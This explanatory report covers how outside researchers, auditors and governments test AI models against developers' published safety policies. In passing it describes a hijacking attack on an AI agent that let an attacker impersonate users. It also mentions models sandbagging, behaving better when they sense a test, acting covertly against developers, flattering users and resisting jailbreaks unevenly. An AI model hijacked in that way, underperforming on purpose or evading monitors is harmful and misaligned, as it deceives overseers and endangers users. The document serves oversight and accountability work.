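# Independent testing of AI models against their developers' safety policies: who sets the rules, who checks them, and who can act

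## What developers promise and who checks it

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents describing how the models should behave and how the company will manage the risks. Outside researchers, auditors and government bodies try to find out whether the products people use match these documents.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a document it calls a constitution, which tells Claude never to "deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing some other AI character. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes this rule as an example of the document's finer detail. Almost anyone can test the rule, since that takes only an account and a sincere question. If Claude breaks it, Anthropic can retrain the model, and a business that offers Claude under its own brand can rewrite its instructions to the model. A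 researcher who catches a shop's chatbot claiming to be human can publish the transcript but can't force a change. A regulator or a court could do more, but only where a law or contract makes the false answer grounds for legal action.

Most promises are harder to check than this one.

### The documents

Developers make their promises in several sorts of document, and it is easy to hold a company to the wrong one.

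A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, so the customer is usually at fault for a breach. Anthropic's latest revision of its policy takes effect on 12 November 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, a business that uses Claude in decisions about people's health, finances or legal rights must have a qualified human oversee those decisions and tell the people affected. Nobody can tell from conversations with Claude whether a business meets these requirements.

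A behaviour specification, or "spec", describes how a model should act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shared the first draft of its spec on 8 May 2024, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", which has five levels in the October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025). At the top are root rules, which nobody can override, followed by system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change. Next come instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly waives the guideline against swearing. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the ranking is largely unchanged in the current edition of 29 October 2026.

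Before calling a response a violation, a tester has to know the rule's level, which determines whether a user can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted. The model should generally oblige, despite a lower-level rule against abuse, but it should not help build a bomb no matter what the user says.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Most of its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers factors Claude should weigh, but it also sets a few absolute bans, including one on giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

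Specs are still uncommon. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety, found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan likewise counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having one. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

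A spec is partly a target for future behavior. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and with the October 2026 edition it acknowledged again that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A failed test may therefore show a broken promise or a goal that OpenAI has not yet reached, and testers cannot tell which from the transcript alone.

OpenAI also keeps revising the text. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision on 18 August, and ten weeks later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company regrouped the whole document under five values. It also moved the rule on controlling side effects (unwanted consequences of a model's actions, such as deleted files) from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. That may change little in practice, but a test result is hard to interpret without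 knowing the date of the version used in the test.

The public text also doesn't contain everything. OpenAI acknowledges that the published Spec may leave out details, and Anthropic reserves the right to give Claude extra guidelines on topics such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests, though these should never conflict with the constitution.

A safety framework is narrower than a spec and deals with severe risks. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards OpenAI requires as the risks grow, while the Spec covers conduct in every kind of situation. A model that flatters its users into bad decisions may therefore breach a spec in a way the framework doesn't cover.

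A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, giving test results and safeguards. Outsiders often cannot find a result in it for each rule in the developer's spec. Chan gives the example of the card for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. In it, OpenAI discussed how the model avoids destroying data, but did not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should, which the Spec also covers. Developers can also give little detail about how they reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

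### What evidence each promise needs

The kind of promise a developer makes matters more to a tester than the document it appears in. Some promises cover what the model does, some cover what the company does, and some cover what the company will not do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

OpenAI's rule that its models should never generate sexual content involving minors is a promise about behaviour, so anyone with access to a model can test it by sampling the output. A single violation disproves the promise, but clean answers can only limit how often the model is likely to fail. Suppose a tester draws 300 conversations at random and finds no violations. A model that broke the rule once in every hundred conversations would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above roughly 1%. That is not very reassuring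 for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because even a lower rate could produce many violations.

Sampling also works better for some rules than others. Chan points out that a ban on certain content is easier to assess than a rule for balancing two principles, and that users may not recognise some violations, such as manipulation. Evaluators also worry that models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI has a relevant root-level rule. As thezvi reports it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being an evaluation.

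Developers also make promises about process. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Chatting with a model cannot show whether a company kept that pledge, because the model can give the same answers whether or not it was carefully tested before release. The evidence is in test logs, contracts, staff time and the record of who signed off.

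Behaviour specs also contain process promises. In the Spec, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (instructions that it inserts and that users may not know about) to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also promises to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The company describes these as commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour. An outsider might well detect a slant in ChatGPT's answers, but would need to examine training objectives and internal messages to find out whether anyone intended it.

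In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments because of an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. The comments were public, but outsiders could not see what safeguards xAI had to stop an employee from making such a change. Chan observes that the risk framework xAI issued that August still described no such safeguards. He mentions one partial remedy, hardware-signed attestation, which would let outsiders verify that the system prompt in use matches the published one. It might reduce performance somewhat, and it would verify only that one claim.

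A threshold promise commits a developer not to deploy a model under stated conditions. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies undertook to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. Checking such a promise takes two kinds of evidence that the public lacks. The first is a measurement of what the model can do without its safeguards. A member of the public who asks for help with hacking may get a refusal, which is evidence that the safeguard works but does not show how capable the model is at hacking without it. The second is a record of the company's decision, showing what results it had, what threshold it had set beforehand, and whether it changed that threshold.

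Outsiders can therefore sample behaviour for themselves, within limits, but for process and thresholds they depend on records that the developer holds.

### The parties

The developer trains the model, writes its safety policies and tests it before anyone else does. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

A deployer is a business that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a shop with a chatbot or a hospital with a tool for drafting notes. OpenAI calls such a business a "developer", while Anthropic calls it an "operator". Under the current Spec, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, deployers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within whatever room is left. A deployer can change a model's behaviour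 considerably by instructing it or training it further. For this reason, Chan thinks specs written by deployers might be more useful to the public than the developer's own, since a legal-advice firm knows far better than OpenAI how a model should handle a question about eviction.

External evaluators include research non-profits, commercial auditors and consultancies, and academics. Among the non-profits, METR studies how well models can act on their own, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Accenture, a consultancy, is placing evaluators inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. One advocate interviewed by NPR estimated that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work.

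Government institutes are public bodies whose technical staff test models, mostly by agreement with the developer. A regulator has the legal power to demand documents and to penalise a company that withholds them or breaks the rules. The European Union's AI Office, for example, receives specs from developers who have signed the EU's code of practice. Courts act last and most slowly, and only when somebody brings a case. A court then decides whether a published promise had any legal force, and it can order the developer to hand over internal records.

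### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People use these three words loosely. NPR's account, for example, uses "evaluation" for both tests of the model and checks on a company's safety protocols. The distinctions are useful because each method tests something different.

In an evaluation, a tester gives a model a fixed set of questions or scenarios and scores the responses. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software, while behavioural evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as lying or going beyond the task. To test the rule against denying being an AI, a tester might write several hundred conversations in which a user sincerely asks whether Claude is an AI, then report the share in which it answers truthfully, known as an adherence rate.

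Red teaming is a search for failures in which the tester plays the adversary and adapts to the model's responses. To test whether Claude will claim to be human, for example, a tester might build up an elaborate role-play over fifty messages before asking, and a single conversation in which Claude makes the claim counts as success. Such a finding is valuable, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the same failure. A red team that finds nothing may only have lacked time or imagination.

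An auditor checks a developer's claim against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see. If Anthropic reported a 99% adherence rate for the rule, an auditor would want to know who wrote the test conversations, whether anyone discarded a bad run, and whether the tested model was the one customers got. An auditor may also run evaluations, but auditing promises about process and thresholds mostly involves reading records and questioning staff.

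### How outside testing began, 2022 to 2024

This is a historical account, and many of the arrangements have since changed. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of dangerous capabilities. That year she founded ARC Evals on her own within the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. ARC Evals became independent in December 2023 under the name METR.

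METR began by asking only whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself across the internet. The models of the time were bad at this. According to TIME's early 2024 profile of METR, researchers gave the model every advantage they could, including the best prompts they could find, suitable tools and extra training on the component tasks. If the model still got nowhere near self-replication, METR could be fairly confident that it would not manage it after release either.

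The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, including a commitment to test new models for the ability to copy themselves. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI and said that companies must share independent test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2023 the Bletchley Declaration, with 29 signatories including the United States and China, placed responsibility for safety testing on the developers of the most powerful systems. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans that relied on showing a system to be safe before deploying it.

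The people expected to do the testing were less sure. "The evals are not ready," METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME, and an official at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, admitted that nobody yet had a systematic way of evaluating models. Sixteen companies still made further promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These promises tied release decisions to measurements that the testers themselves considered immature.

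In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports. The agreements were voluntary. That November the institute and its British counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

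## The case for developers setting the policy and choosing the testers

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let government institutes test their models in 2024, and much of the industry wants outside testing to stay voluntary. On this view, the company that builds a model should write its safety policy and test the model first, then bring in outsiders it chooses for specific tasks. Companies that hold this view can still support regulation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, while OpenAI continued to choose its own assessors.

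### The developers' reasons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and the report describes how member firms use outside testers. It argues that outside assessment can complement the work of internal teams but can't replace it, because those teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". The developer is also the one who can retrain the model or repair a safeguard when a tester finds a fault.

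The need for secrecy is another argument for letting developers choose the testers. A detailed description of how a filter catches questions about pathogens would help people get past it. Some tests also need a version of the model with little safety training, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Both are trade secrets as well as security risks.

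Developers also argue that rule-makers are too slow. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Companies now sell agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, so a law that had prescribed the chatbot tests would already need rewriting. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* similarly says that a framework that tried to prescribe every safeguard "could quickly become obsolete".

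These are good reasons to involve the developer closely and to keep test methods out of statutes, but weaker reasons to let the developer choose the tester. A law could require an independent assessment, let the assessor choose the method, and impose strict confidentiality. Developers would still have to explain their systems to the assessor.

### Three functions of outside assessment

The Forum divides outside assessment into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

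Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose a company asks its model questions about laboratory procedures to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An outside biologist might check whether those procedures are really the hard part of making a weapon, or whether the questions only measure general knowledge of microbiology. An assessor can also rerun the tests, which is most useful when a model has scored just below a danger threshold, or review how the company got from its test results to its decision to release the model. Each method can miss problems. A reviewer who reads only the test design won't notice mistakes in how the test was run, and a reviewer of safety documents sees the safeguards as the company designed them, which may not be how they work in practice.

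In a robustness assessment, outside testers bring their own methods. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such case. In July 2025, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI presents the collaboration as an example of quick feedback leading to fixes.

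This is a strong example for the developers' side. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team understand how the system fitted together, and OpenAI could act on the results. The example also shows what in-house testing can miss, and OpenAI itself cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside assessors.

Supplementation means giving the developer extra expertise or staff. A company with few biologists might hire a biosecurity specialist to design a test that the company's own employees will run. This is useful but, as the Forum notes, the specialist isn't judging any of the company's claims. The phrase "we worked with outside experts" in a system card may mean only this kind of help.

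Developers decide which functions to combine. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, with more independent testing as the model gets closer. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but the developer's own tests normally establish that distance. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will also order too little outside scrutiny.

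### What OpenAI wants assessors to examine

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. The document rests on two definitions, which Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, such as "this model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon". The company should state the risks and conditions the claim covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must include a statement of the remaining risk.

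OpenAI named four areas for review:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors would examine the argument for training a model, evaluating it, using it inside the company or releasing it. They would ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions the company had set itself. They would also ask whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting round restrictions.
- **Safeguards.** Assessors would try to break the protections with "grey box" access, meaning some inside knowledge of the system but not all of it. They would also test how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.
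- **Dangerous capabilities.** Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the categories as chemical, biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement, the last being a model's ability to help build better models.
- **Serious misalignment incidents.** Assessors would investigate cases in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

This is an ambitious list. OpenAI is inviting outsiders to examine whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, which is a question about process.

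OpenAI sets out seven principles for how assessments should run. According to Punto Informatico, the assessor and company should agree on a clear question, and access should be proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. OpenAI also wants transparent standards and methods, competent and independent assessors, and publication that protects confidential material. Constantin adds that developers would get time to fix problems before the findings are published, and could request redactions.

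Computer security researchers usually report a vulnerability privately and publish it once the vendor has fixed it. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent immediately, it would have shown criminals how to carry it out. This reason for delay doesn't apply to every finding. If an assessor discovers that a company skipped a step in its own safety procedure, publishing that helps no attacker, and a delay mainly spares the company embarrassment. A publication rule should distinguish between these cases.

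### The White House Accord

A week later, on 29 September 2026, six companies jointly promised outside assessment by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed it alongside executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord commits each company to monitor models, work with an outside auditor, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

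The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause, under which the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed, and the company would have kept its promise. The clause does not require the auditor to assess whether the control is good enough.

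The Accord creates no legal requirement, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing".

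Supporters can fairly reply that the Accord publicly commits rival companies to the principle that management shouldn't be the only judge of its own controls. National Law Review compares this with the audits that banks and public companies undergo. The comparison is somewhat generous to the Accord, since regulators can punish those businesses. But the signatories left room for law, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. Meanwhile, a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

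### Testing by a rival: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

A competitor has the skill to test a frontier model and little reason to overstate its safety. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

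Neither company's models were clearly better overall. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at putting system instructions ahead of conflicting user requests, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, though it judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as Claude overall. It also found some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except o3.

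So OpenAI and Anthropic each published something creditable about the other and something unflattering about itself, which is more than sceptics of industry testing might have expected. But the exercise was limited. The models were already on sale, so no result could have delayed a release. Each company had developed its tests largely on its own models, and the scenarios were artificial, so close comparisons between the two sets of models are unreliable. Most importantly for the study of written policies, each company tested the other's models for behaviour that it cared about itself, and neither set out to measure how faithfully those models followed their developer's published rules. The exercise also depended on both companies being willing to take part.

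### Who picks the tester, the question and the timing

Critics of the developers' approach say the tested party has too much control over the test. In November 2026 OpenAI announced pilot assessments by the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

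SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and cut back its plans, but it got four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that such schedules happen because the companies have "all the bargaining power". A tester who insists on a month may not get to test at all.

Even if every tester were honest and every report accurate, the public would still get incomplete information, because testers produce no report on a question that the company turns down.

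The pilots differ a good deal when judged against the Forum's three functions. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, which is a robustness assessment. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is confirmation. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. That looks much more like supplementation, even though Goodfire will also publish what it finds. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* nevertheless groups all four pilots under one heading and says the programme supports the company's commitments under the Accord.

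OpenAI responded to critics by telling NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues more generally that standards "must be grounded in credible evaluation practice", so the practice has to come first. Developers can also point out that testers working with their permission do publish awkward findings. For instance, a recent METR report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development prompted calls for new regulation.

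The reply is fair for embedded work, because Anthropic announced the field's first such partnership only in mid-September 2026, and two months is not long to develop a standard. It is much less convincing for ordinary testing before release. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that prescribed standards did not exist, and developers were still giving the same answer fifteen months later. Meanwhile, several evaluation organisations have adopted their own minimum conditions, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI didn't need a pilot to learn that SecureBio's four days fell well short of that.

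Whether the pilots produce a usable standard will depend largely on what the assessors can report about the terms of the arrangements. If they publish what they asked for and didn't get, other testers will know what to insist on. If they publish only their findings, the companies, which are meeting under the Accord to write the standards, will know far more than anyone else about how the arrangements worked.

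## The case for independent testers

Many researchers think no company should certify that it has kept its own promises, however good its staff. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker.

These critics propose two remedies. One is to put auditors inside the company, with access to its records and staff. The other is for outsiders to test products without the company's permission and publish what they find. The same people often support both, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the main proposal for each. But auditors and uninvited testers would see different things and have different obligations.

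### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for inside auditors. They would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Several of them have an interest in the proposal as well as experience of the problem, because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which are obvious candidates to carry out such audits.

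The plan covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as an agent deleting critical files
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. They found that the list covered every seriously harmful incident involving a frontier system, meaning a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. They left out slower changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

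The most important choice Brundage and colleagues make is to audit the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about its developer, a mistake they call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, including research models and special versions for particular customers, and the best-known model may behave better than the rest. The company may also loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, which changes the risk even though the model is the same. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out piece by piece as an agent. And a company may protect its public product well but store the model weights on poorly secured servers, where a thief could take the model without its filters.

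Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance too. Records of how a company used its chips might reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressures they were under, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit might last three weeks or several years, and anyone relying on it needs to know how long it took. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe.

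| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could catch | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; selected documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
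| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; full safety cases; past incidents; interviews across departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; a released model that differs from the tested one | Problems in areas they did not sample; sustained deception |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models and training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
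| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips themselves; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checking published policies. At AAL-1 the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, while at AAL-2 the auditor gathers the kind of evidence needed to check promises about process, by rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, reading the records of release decisions, and asking staff whether they make decisions the way the policy describes.

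In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if heavy investment began soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for situations such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

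### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

In an AAL-1 audit, a small team gets three weeks of access to the model, with and without its filters. The team asks its own private questions about laboratory work, tries to trick the model into helping, and reads the company's summary of its safeguards. If it finds nothing, it can report that it saw no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably give such help.

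That is much weaker than the company's claim. A more skilled team might have got more out of the model, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. The company might have an undisclosed version with further training in virology. The team also has only the company's word that the version it tested is the one customers will get.

At AAL-4, several independent teams could inspect the weights and search the training data for dangerous virology. Tamper-evident records would account for the company's chips, making a secret version of the model very hard to hide. Hardware checks would confirm that customers were using the tested model with its safeguards on. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, and an employee who knew of a hidden copy could collect a reward for reporting it. The auditors could then support the claim even if they assumed the company was trying to deceive them.

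They would still have to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and whether their questions measure it. The higher levels do much more to remove doubts about a company's honesty than to settle scientific disputes about measurement.

### Access, continuity and the auditors themselves

Auditors need access to a company's internal information, but they must keep their tests secret from the company, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that keep each side's secrets from the other. For the most sensitive documents, they suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, much as firms considering a merger let an isolated team read confidential files. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as financial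 auditors do. This would differ substantially from voluntary testing, in which a refusal need never become public.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a major training run, release or incident. Software would monitor faster changes, such as an altered filter. Each certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depended on, and would be downgraded automatically if either changed significantly. Nobody has yet agreed on how big a change must be to count as significant.

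The auditors need rules too. A lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and an audit firm shouldn't depend on one client for much of its income or mix auditing with consulting. People moving between developers and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period. Auditors should choose their own measures and be able to widen an inquiry if they find something suspicious. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections would go on record.

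Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The audited company's board would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

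### Testing without permission

Outside researchers have already found serious flaws without these formal arrangements. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of released models that exposed weaknesses in less widely used languages. Other researchers showed that customers could remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own service.

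A good test often looks like misuse. To find out whether a model will write hate speech, a tester has to ask for some, which the usage policy probably forbids. The company's terms of service then let it close the account or even sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised existing images. It gave no warning or justification, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

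A ban can disrupt much more than one experiment, since a researcher's other projects may depend on the same account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes this as an implicit threat to anyone who demonstrates a safety flaw. Some researchers respond by choosing milder tests or sharing their results only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out anyone the risk deterred entirely.

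Lawsuits are a more remote danger. In the United States, companies can sue over unauthorised access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. How these laws apply to tricking a chatbot is complicated. OpenAI has accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to build its copyright case. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic, but it might still worry a university's lawyers.

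### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

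Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by calling themselves researchers, because the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a flaw to commit fraud would not be protected. Keeping accounts open is harder, because a company may have to decide about a suspicious account immediately. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for research using Meta's social media data, or the company could offer an independent appeal after a ban. Vetting works only if companies accept institutions that criticize them as well as friendly ones.

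A tester who gets a model to break the rule against generating sexual content involving minors may have committed a crime, particularly with an image generator. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, so governments would have to protect testers who do this work.

Developers have adopted the idea unevenly. OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though its boundaries remained unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta limited their protection to conventional security problems and kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this discretion the most important thing to change, because it lets a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it dislikes.

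In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HackerOne says it covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or draw out unintended outputs. Companies that join promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop reports that these companies can advertise this with a banner on their HackerOne page.

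Each company chooses whether to join the AI safe harbour, so a tester has to check before starting. Anthropic, for example, takes reports through HackerOne, but using the platform doesn't by itself commit a company to the safe harbour. A company that promises not to sue can still close a tester's account.

### Where to send a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test conventional software for weaknesses, told the 2024 workshop that his old field had rules about whom to notify and when. In AI, he would write a paper and post it online. If other businesses had built on the flawed model, he didn't know whether to warn only the developer or those businesses too. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a scheme for "coordinated flaw disclosure", Freedom to Tinker reported. It would adapt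 software security's disclosure rules and add a way to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw.

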